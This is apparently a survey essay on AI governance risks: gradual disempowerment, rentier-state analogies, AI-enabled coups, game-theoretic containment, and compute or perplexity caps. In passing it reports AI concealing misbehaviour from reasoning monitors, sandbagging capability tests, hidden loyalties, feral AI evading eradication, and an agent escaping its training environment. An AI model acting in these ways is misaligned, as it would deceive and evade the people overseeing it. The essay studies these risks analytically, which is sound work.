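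Müller and colleagues also note that once developers publish an AI's software, thousands of people can modify and copy it, and some will select versions that grab attention or get past filters. Boudry compares this to medieval crop varieties and dog breeds, which thousands of people shaped through separate decisions. Their different tastes produced variety, and similar variety among AI systems makes it less likely that all of them will become selfish in the same way. Where the result is harmful, as with cigarettes that companies designed to be addictive, Boudry blames human greed. Even if that is right, the product still harms smokers, and a market that rewards addictive AI fails to serve people whether or not the process counts as natural selection.

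On deception, Boudry argues that current AI mostly continues whatever story its users set up, and that companies retrain systems that behave badly. The point about stories fits an AI that someone has asked to play a villain better than it fits the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Retraining is a form of domestication, but in Lo and Zhao's model it can also favour concealment. They cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalized AI for misbehaviour visible in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the AI kept misbehaving but hid it.

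Boudry expects some AI to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice. Eradicating it would then be difficult, because each attempt would spare the copies best at evading it, as antibiotics spare resistant bacteria. Boudry still doubts that this would be a catastrophe. Computer viruses and security software have been in an arms race for decades and neither side has won, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But much of the defence against feral AI would consist of well-behaved AI hunting it, so it would depend on breeders having kept most AI tame.

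## Concentration of power and governments that no longer need citizens

Even if AI always obeys, much depends on whom it obeys. A government that can use machines to work, fight and keep records depends less on everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this reduced dependence could be enough for humanity to lose its influence over its own institutions, without a sudden jump in capability or an AI that plots to seize power.

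### Why institutions serve people at all

The argument starts from the claim that two kinds of pressure keep today's economies, states and cultures giving people much of what they want, though imperfectly. One is deliberate, as when people vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. The other comes from institutions' dependence on people. A coffee chain needs baristas and customers with wages to spend, so it has to offer something to both. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received around 60% of GDP for over a century.

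States depend on people for taxes, security and the everyday running of the law. A government that taxes wages gains when its citizens are healthy and educated. A government whose soldiers come from the population can't treat that population too badly, because the soldiers may refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments needed educated workers and democracy followed about two generations later.

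Culture also depends on people, because ideas have needed human believers to spread. A belief that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. That limit weakens if AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates. An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

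In the next step, AI replaces human work in all three spheres. Those spheres then depend less on people, and the deliberate pressures weaken. Strikes can't halt work that machines do, and a company loses little money when people without incomes boycott it. Competition pushes firms and governments to make this change even if they don't want to, because those that keep humans closely involved in every decision will be slower than rivals that don't. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the replacement.

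People might stay rich while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They compare it to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than before but have little influence in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even food or housing, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

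### How a loss in one sphere spreads

These institutions can check one another, as when governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but they can also spread harmful influence to one another. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape legislation and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have more money for lobbying and advertising, while the workers they replaced would have less.

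Solving one problem can make another worse. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost a job. Household incomes recover, but citizens now depend on the state's payments. The remedy works only as long as the state remains responsive to them, and it has less reason to do so as it stops relying on their taxes. Some of the redistribution schemes discussed earlier reduce this risk by giving people shares that they own.

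Regulating culture has the same drawback. A government with the power to protect people from manipulative AI can also decide what they may read. Because the incentive to replace people exists in every sphere at once, Kulveit and colleagues see no reason to expect one sphere to keep working well enough to correct the others.

This argument shows the direction of the pressure, but it doesn't estimate whether that pressure is stronger than the laws, habits and angry voters that push the other way. Some evidence comes from countries where the government already has little need for its citizens' taxes.

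### States that live on oil

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, base their case on rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Many of these states suffer from the resource curse, meaning that they grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. The intelligence curse is the AI equivalent, in which governments and companies lose their incentive to invest in people once they get their income from AI.

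Drago and Laine think powerful actors care about ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power, through votes or credible threats. AI removes the first reason directly, but not the second.

A made-up calculation shows how much the second reason can matter. Suppose schools and hospitals cost a ruler $10 billion a year and bring in $6 billion in extra taxes. They also reduce the chance of losing power by five percentage points, which is worth $5 billion to a ruler who values staying in power at $100 billion. The total benefit is $11 billion, so the ruler funds them. If machines replace the tax income, the benefit falls to $5 billion and the ruler closes them. But in a country with fair elections, closing them might raise the chance of losing power by 30 points. Keeping them open is then worth $30 billion to the ruler, even if they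 bring in no taxes.

Some oil states have looked after their citizens and others have not. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, had a single autocrat from then on, and earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand live births to 9, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the oil money. Oman's record contradicts Irwin and colleagues, who write that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, and who want governments to pass their token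 tax before the incentive to look after citizens disappears.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats each ruler faced. Rulers who have reason to fear a revolt buy off the population with public services, and rulers who feel safe keep the money. Neither government needed its citizens' taxes, so the difference came from the second of Drago and Laine's reasons.

Norway, by contrast, had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press, before it discovered oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each Norwegian. The pattern seems to extend beyond Norway. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study in which Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies beforehand escaped this effect.

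The Democratic Republic of the Congo is a weaker example of the resource curse than Drago and Laine suggest. They contrast its $24 trillion of untapped minerals with the 73.5% of its people who lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But unmined minerals bring in no revenue, and the World Bank blames a long history of war and instability as well as authoritarian rule.

Drago and Laine also treat the makeup of government revenue as a warning sign. They write that the intelligence curse is taking hold when other countries' revenues start to look like those of states that rely on oil or mining. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and mining supplies about a third of Congo's. Yet Norway and Congo, with almost the same share, treat their citizens very differently. The share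 indicates how well a government could manage without taxing its people's work, but how it then acts depends on whether they can remove it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

No oil state has been able to do without people altogether. Equatorial Guinea's president needs guards, and Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil. These countries are evidence about governments that need their citizens less, so they may understate what would happen to citizens whose government did not need them at all.

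Drago and Laine give further reasons to expect AI to be worse than oil. AI won't run out, whereas oil will, which is why Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries and has loosened some restrictions on women in the process. They also doubt that others could follow Oman's route, because a ruler who buys off the population under threat can return to repression when the threat passes. AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones might end that threat permanently. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse.

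Masi and Ricciuti's evidence suggests it helps that many leading AI companies are in the United States, which had elections and independent courts long before it had AI. China, the other leading country, has no competitive national elections. Rich countries' support for the old comes partly from workers who expect to retire themselves, so this support, which Trammell and Ho took as a hopeful sign, may not carry over to a society in which nobody works.

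Older history suggests that power is more concentrated when rulers need fewer people for war. Drago and Laine draw on work by Morgan MacInnes and colleagues about how competition shapes states. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield, and power became centralised. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men. Massed infantry replaced the chariot elite, power spread out again and economic inequality fell. An army of machines would need even fewer people than a chariot army did.

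### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

The loss of that military role is a central concern of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. At present even a dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse, delay or warn others. AI systems loyal to a single leader could replace them.

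Suppose a coup needs a hundred officers, each with a 90% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is less than one in 30,000. If copies of one AI replace them, the copies in effect make a single decision, and the chance is 90%. The real difference is smaller, because officers influence one another and coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stood aside. But replacing officers with copies still removes many separate chances for someone to refuse.

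A democracy could create such a force without anyone intending a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival country rises and the military hurries to buy robot soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which takes priority in a conflict, so the robots would obey some illegal orders.

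The danger can also start inside an AI company. Its leaders might give AI systems a hidden loyalty, which those systems could build into the next generation, including the versions that armies buy. Or a few executives or officials might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for political strategy or weapons design. Alignment in the usual technical sense does not protect against this, because an AI can be fully aligned with a person who is planning a coup. These scenarios assume AI that outperforms top human experts at the relevant tasks and robots that can replace soldiers.

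A commitment problem might deter potential accomplices who understand it. A general who helps a leader take power this way cannot be sure of keeping any of it, because the new ruler could soon replace the general with a machine. A leader who needs no accomplices would not face this problem.

Forethought's safeguards would give machines some of the resistance that human staff now provide. Developers would train AI to follow the law and refuse to assist coups, have outside groups test whether it does, audit it for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several independent bodies. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to seize power. The earlier arithmetic about officers also applies to suppliers. If each of three independent suppliers' AI has a 10% chance of obeying an illegal order, the chance that all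 three obey is 0.1%. The benefit shrinks if the suppliers train their systems in similar ways, or if one supplier's machines are enough for a coup.

Forethought acknowledges that a determined leader could dismantle many of these protections on the way to power. Some, such as technical limits that a supplier enforces, are harder to remove because another party must consent. Forethought also argues that today's leaders have good reason to accept limits on everyone, since none of them knows who will be strongest later. It thinks such measures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work starts now. Reaching those levels depends on courts, legislatures and auditors staying independent, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to erode that independence.

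### Large firms and local governments

Power could also concentrate through ordinary business. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes one way this could happen, which he treats as a tail risk (unlikely but disastrous). In his scenario, governments want growth and fear falling behind their rivals, so they exempt AI companies from many of the usual rules. The companies use this advantage to buy other businesses, including energy and logistics. Because AI matters for national security, the largest AI companies become partners of the state. They can then put pressure on a whole country by cutting off its access to AI, much as a general strike does by withdrawing labour.

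At that point the mutual dependence between owners and workers breaks down. Elites no longer gain from public education and have no incentive to support a basic income. Carvalho points out that the rich countries built their welfare states after industrialisation brought political upheaval and the threat of socialist revolution. If so, European workers got pensions for much the same reason Omanis got hospitals, and a population that poses no threat would lose both.

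Carvalho adds a feedback loop that could make human labour lose its value faster than AI improves. People who expect to compete with machines put less effort into learning, and children see fewer adults succeeding through skill. As human ability falls, weaker AI can replace it. Output might even shrink in this scenario, whereas total wages rise in Restrepo's model. The models differ because Restrepo takes people's skills as given.

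Carvalho's main remedy is competition policy, which may be needed even if the AI boom fails. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb weaker rivals unless regulators act first. But this remedy addresses only part of the problem. Competition among ten AI companies would prevent any one of them from holding a country to ransom alone, but the companies still wouldn't need human workers. Carvalho accepts that mutual dependence can break down and human skills can decline even when AI companies face competition.

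In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) raises a similar worry that does not depend on monopolies. He divides workers into two groups that the covid-19 pandemic made visible. Networkers could work from home by receiving information, applying what they knew and sending out new information. Caretakers had to look after people and things in person. Networkers include many of the well-paid staff who guide large organisations, and AI could learn their work from the digital records they leave.

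Earlier technology replaced muscle with motors, while electric communication made human thought more useful over long distances. This created millions of office jobs in companies and governments, and the educated middle class that filled them may have helped democracy spread in the twentieth century. Myerson fears that AI will reverse this by making administration cheap. Organisations could then grow larger while fewer people direct them. Breaking up AI companies would not stop this, because cheap administration helps every large organisation, including governments.

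Myerson therefore wants to strengthen the local foundations of political institutions. He had argued in a 2025 interview, the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Conversation with Roger Myerson*, that local democracy holds democracies together. His earlier work on federalism suggests that it does so because a mayor or governor with a real budget can build a record of good government, and national leaders then face rivals whom voters have reason to trust. Myerson would also tax AI to subsidise human education, particularly in places where so many jobs disappear that children grow up without seeing adults at work.

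Local government would also reinforce Forethought's proposals, because a leader who wants to remove a safeguard has more people to overcome if regions have their own officials and police. But the caretakers' importance would last only until robots could do their work, which would make them as replaceable as the networkers. Local offices would then have only their legal authority to rely on, and a central government with a machine army might not respect it.

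### Whether people would let it happen

Scenarios of slow decline often give ordinary people only a small role. The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects to this in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that Kulveit and colleagues do not specify the social mechanisms through which people and organisations would respond to AI. In their scenario, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. History has few examples of such a large change meeting so little resistance.

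Jedlička lists several mechanisms that could change the course of events. Some people may organise against AI and others in its defence. Countries may adopt it at different speeds and learn from one another's mistakes. Expectations can also affect events, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore predicts that, because people expect general AI, the greatest upheaval could come before it arrives. He calls this a social singularity.

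Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and explain why it might fail, but the objection still affects the timing of their scenario. Workers who foresee their replacement can strike while their labour still matters, and voters can demand a share of AI capital while politicians still need them. However, conflict may not favour the public, because a government that expects unrest has a reason to automate its police sooner.

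*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a more specific mechanism, in which AI-run information systems draw attention to dramatic short-term crises, so governments keep moving money and experts away from long-term problems. Officials lose the ability to judge what AI recommends and delegate more to it, and the values built into these systems become hard to revise. In simulations, human institutions pass the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years with standard remedies such as a right to contest AI decisions. These dates depend on the model's assumptions. Sahoo supplies the missing detail but does not answer Jedlička's complaint about one-sided feedback, because the mechanisms again reinforce one another. The suggested remedies are more useful than the dates, and include constitutionally protected budgets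 for long-term work and a requirement that people deliberate on major decisions, even if this causes delay.

Researchers disagree about how much time people have to respond. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard advanced AI as transformative but expect the pace of transformation to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. They see existing institutions as an important source of stability but think those institutions need serious reform. They also think society has neglected resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, in favour of making AI itself safe.

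If Kapoor and colleagues are right, countries could pass the laws and create the local powers that Carvalho, Forethought and Myerson call for before governments stop needing people. But a slow transition could still be dangerous, because the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe is itself gradual. Human organisations also set the pace only while they remain in charge of the work. Any company or ministry that removes its human bottleneck can move faster than the others, which then have a reason to copy it. Even with more time, reformers would have to overcome that pressure.

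Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more sceptical that governments could stop needing people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that AGI does not promise a truly post-human bureaucracy. They think large language models reorganise relations among people, much as markets and bureaucracies do, and that it is a mistake to see them as agents in the making. On this view, rulers would still depend on people, though perhaps on different ones. This is plausible for a ministry that uses chatbots to draft letters, but it would no longer hold if AI could do every official's job.

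AI could also strengthen the public. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and against their past statements, which now takes time and expertise. Better-informed voters would make elections a stronger restraint on politicians, but they would gain little if those in power could ignore the result.

### Who is included in the bargain

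People who want change but can't bring it about don't affect whether an arrangement is stable. If a few hundred people control all the AI in a country and are content with how they share its output, the arrangement can last no matter how many others object. Mohseni's chokepoint result showed that a small group can gain from a bargain with AI that leaves the majority worse off than before.

Any of these arrangements can leave power with a small group of people. Under subordination, the human with final authority over AI could be a single president. Under an arrangement based on exchange, AI might trade only with the people who own land and power stations. A treaty to contain AI could leave only a few governments with powerful systems. The people excluded would see little difference between these outcomes and rule by AI, except in who gave the orders.

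Splits within a ruling group have sometimes helped people outside it, because a losing faction could promise them rights in return for their support. The offer made sense when outsiders could help by fighting, working or voting. If their help would make no difference, a losing faction would gain more from acquiring more machines than from offering rights.

People excluded from power need not be poor. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger, giving everyone today's average income would take 1% of output, and even mildly generous owners might pay that. Giving everyone a vote that counted would be a much larger concession, since the majority could use it to take control of the other 99%. Owners who felt goodwill towards everyone else could therefore support them in comfort indefinitely and still have a strong reason never to let them decide anything.

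## Containment by law, agreement or threat

People who expect to lose their say once machines can replace them have a reason to stop AI before that point. Containment can take several forms. A ban forbids everyone from building a certain kind of system. A capability ceiling allows systems below a measured limit, which governments could later raise. Mutual deterrence needs no rule, because each state holds back for fear that a rival would wreck its project.

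Engineers also use "containment" to mean locking a single AI inside a computer with no outside connection. This does not stop another company from building a more capable one. Whether containment by law, agreement or threat lasts depends on whether any state or firm able to break it would gain by doing so.

### When rivals hold back

Suppose two states have agreed not to build general AI, and each decides every year whether to keep the agreement. A state's payoff for the year is R if both keep the agreement, T if only that state breaks it, P if both break it, and S if only the other state breaks it. If T > R > P > S, this is a prisoner's dilemma, like Salib and Goldstein's game between humans and AI. If the states chose only once, both would break the agreement. When they choose every year, they may both keep it, because breaking it this year would lead the other state to break it in later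 years.

Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives next year's payoff relative to this year's. Suppose each state keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, and then races forever. Keeping it is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it brings T once and P every year afterwards, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is therefore at least as good as cheating if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

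With R at 3 and P at 1, the threshold is 0.5 when T is 5 and about 0.98 when T is 100. A government that discounts the future by 4% a year has a δ of about 0.96, so it would keep the agreement when T is 5 but break it when T is 100.

Slow detection makes restraint harder to sustain. If cheating stays hidden for k years, the cheater collects T in each of them, and δ^k, rather than δ, has to reach the threshold. With δ at 0.96, the agreement survives a detection delay of up to sixteen years if T is 5, but only two years if T is 20.

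This assumes that the cheated state can still retaliate. If the first state to build general AI could permanently disarm its rivals, breaking the agreement might bring it a payoff of 5 every year, compared with 3 for restraint. Restraint is then the worse choice at every value of δ, and a government that cares more about the future is more tempted to cheat because it gives more weight to the permanent gain.

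Permanence can also favour restraint. Suppose the winner has a probability q of losing control of its AI and getting nothing. Winning is then worth 5(1 − q) a year on average, which is less than 3 once q exceeds 0.4. Neither state would then want to build the AI, so the agreement would hold without monitoring or enforcement. If winning were worth 100 a year, q would have to exceed 0.97 for the same result.

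Governments and firms act on what they believe about q, and a single optimist can break the agreement. If ten parties could build general AI, and each has an independent 10% chance of judging the risk acceptable, the chance that all ten hold back is 35%.

### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, aware of the stakes and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions hold, even the leader in a race should want to call it off.

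A rival might stop the leader of an AI race before it finishes. If an American project threatened to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China would have a reason to attack the data centres first. China might not attack if it didn't understand the stakes, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but that is difficult when the project needs enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Tighter security could stop Chinese spies from stealing the work and erasing the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

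Finishing first would also be dangerous. Rivals could match or interrupt slow progress, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, which would leave engineers the least time to work out how to control the system. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and army as over foreign rivals. A race meant to protect democracy could therefore lead to its overthrow, in the way Forethought's report on coups describes.

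Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Each prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both Nash equilibria. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

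10p > 2p + (1 − p),

which means when p is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman accordingly think that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

That threshold is low because holding back alone scores 0, only slightly worse than a mutual race. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states see being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If holding back alone scores −100 instead, a state needs to be 93% sure that its rival will hold back too.

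Another of their examples is closer to this less comfortable case. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. Inspections would change this decision only if they lowered its estimate of the chance that China builds one from 20% to below 10%. A government that doesn't trust the inspectors can therefore be rational to race even when racing is self-defeating.

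The argument is also about superintelligence, a narrower target than general AI. Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI as a whole to fail, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and both will be widespread. They are more hopeful about superintelligence because it does not exist, so no economy depends on it. But AI that could do all paid work would be worth trillions of dollars to civilian businesses. A limit low enough to protect people's jobs would therefore be much harder to agree on than one that only ruled out a superweapon.

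### Restraint by threat

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work. They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating them or to losing control of its AI. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed in return.

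Sabotage could start quietly, with spies reading a company's messages or an insider corrupting the training data so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, a state could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then use missiles, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data centre underground to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

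Deterrence can work where a repeated game fails, when one breach wins permanently, because a state that expects its project to be sabotaged does not expect to win. Suppose success is worth T a year, restraint R, and a wrecked project P. The state holds back if the probability that sabotage succeeds is above (T − R)/(T − P), the same fraction as before. With the earlier numbers, this threshold is 50% when T is 5 and 98% when T is 100.

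Saboteurs may find that standard hard to meet because they may not know when to act. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of the research organisation RAND, questioned the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a training run that leads to superintelligence may look like any other until it is over. Nuclear deterrence also threatens punishment for using a weapon, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires someone to attack first, in peacetime, based on a judgement about what a rival's software will soon be able to do. Destroying a data centre may only delay a project, because its researchers would remember what they had learned.

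The other worry is that attacks could escalate. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that attacks would end only when every party had lost the ability to race or the ability to attack, and that either outcome would probably mean a catastrophic war. Katzke and Futerman think a state might risk a limited strike, expecting only a limited response from its rival.

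Hendrycks and colleagues propose ways to lower these risks. States would tell one another how they would respond to particular acts, build data centres far from cities, and improve their cyberattacks so that they relied less on missiles. They would also allow inspections, so that no state bombed a data centre that was only running chatbots. An AI inspector might examine the code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules.

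The model for this is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's missiles. It lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff they describe to last for decades. They hope it will push states towards verification, so that deterrence leads to an agreement rather than replacing one.

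### Closing the gates

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) calls on governments to stop the race by law. He would allow most AI but not systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would permit a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and a system that answers hard questions on any subject but takes no action of its own. Aguirre calls such systems Tool AI and thinks they could deliver nearly everything people want from AI.

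Aguirre argues that general AI would absorb power instead of giving it to whoever built it. A person in charge of a superintelligence would be like a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not understand what the company was doing, let alone direct it. Leaders who accepted this argument would be much less tempted to cheat, because they would gain little from building general AI.

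Persuasion alone is unlikely to be enough, since a race can end in only a few ways. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the same essay, lists four: the parties agree to stop or someone forces them to, one party wins and stops the rest, they destroy one another's ability to continue, or they all reach superintelligence at about the same time. No one can safely stop alone, so governments have to stop companies and then agree with one another to stop too.

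Much of the restraint on companies would come from liability law. The developer of a system that combined all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if the developer was not at fault. Suppose a firm expects $10 billion in profit from such a system and sees a 5% chance of a disaster costing $300 billion. Its expected bill is $15 billion, so it should stop. But if the firm is worth only $100 billion, it can't pay more than that, so its expected bill falls to $5 billion and the project looks profitable again. Aguirre would therefore make some executives personally liable and let judges order a halt.

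No court can do the same to a great power. For states, Aguirre proposes an international limit on compute, which countries would enforce at home. The limit is meant to give people time to understand AI better or, as some hope, to enhance themselves. It would do little to reduce the pressure on firms to hand decisions to the AI they already have.

### Counting computation

Aguirre would begin with a cap of 10^27 operations on all the computation that goes into a model's output, and a cap of 10^20 operations per second on the speed at which the model runs. Developers would have to report anything above 10^25 operations or 10^18 per second. These limits are generous, since 10^20 operations per second is equivalent to between 100 and 10,000 human brains on the estimates that Restrepo used. Aguirre accepts that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent general AI powerful enough to disrupt society,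 which is why liability has to cover systems below the cap.

An advantage of regulating computation is that inspectors can count it. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Each chip could hold a secret key for signing messages, and inspectors could estimate its location from how quickly it replies, since no signal travels faster than light. If a signed reply arrives within a hundredth of a second of a request, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away.

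Manufacturers could also design chips that connect only to approved chips, which would limit the size of a cluster, or that stop working unless someone renews their licence. Renewal might require signatures from several governments, so that none of them could run a large system without the others' consent. A treaty would then have a penalty that takes effect without anyone having to decide on a war, which most treaties lack.

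The difficulty is that the same amount of computation produces more capability every year, which Epoch AI calls an increase in software efficiency. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^27 operations today would need about 10^25 in five years, an amount that Aguirre's plan would only require to be reported. The cost of hardware for a given performance also falls by about 30% a year. If both trends held for the most capable AI, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost less than $2 million in five years.

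A ceiling on computation would therefore have to keep falling to hold capability constant. Each reduction would extend the rule to smaller machines and more owners, until inspectors were monitoring computers that people use for ordinary work. Enforcement would become more expensive and more intrusive every year, even as the rule became cheaper to break. Aguirre concedes that computation may eventually stop being a useful measure, and that regulators would then have to judge each system by its abilities and risks.

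### Measuring what a model has learned

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a restriction based more directly on ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

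The measure is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a week earlier. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model reads a lot of text and learns to predict each next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

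Perplexity reflects improvements in software, which a count of operations does not, so a limit on perplexity would not need tightening each time someone found a better way to train. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a commenter who prefers it to computation because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

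Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, describes them.

Loss does not reflect the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

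A company could also easily manipulate loss by changing its training in ways that worsen the number without weakening the model. And if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of AI departing from what people intend. Anthropic's models practise in thousands of environments, and the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

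Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder for an outsider to check. An AI might deliberately do badly on a capability test, as in Mohseni's model, and a company's own staff are best placed to say how much AI speeds up their research. Computation is the easiest of these quantities to verify, but it is the weakest indicator of danger.

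### The proposals of late 2026

A ceiling requires more than a measure, and Altman and Brockman's proposal does not give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. In September one of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a restricted training environment. Acting alone, the company then stopped work on its strongest models for a time, and reports that it did so "at a real competitive cost". Without a penalty for rivals that carry on, any company that pauses later would face the same kind of disadvantage.

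A national law could supply the penalty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His later essay, examined in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), also proposes a speed limit on AI that improves itself and outside evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as staff. These evaluators could shorten the time that a breach stays hidden (k in the repeated game).

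Mowshowitz supports much of this but objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do so. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics see the company's warnings as a possible business strategy. This suspicion matters even if it is wrong, because rivals are less likely to accept a limit if they think its author designed it to keep them behind.

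The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. As the headline suggests, a limit set well below the dangerous level of capability can cover products that people already use, and their users and makers will then oppose it. Setting the limit just below that level leaves little time to react to a breach. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

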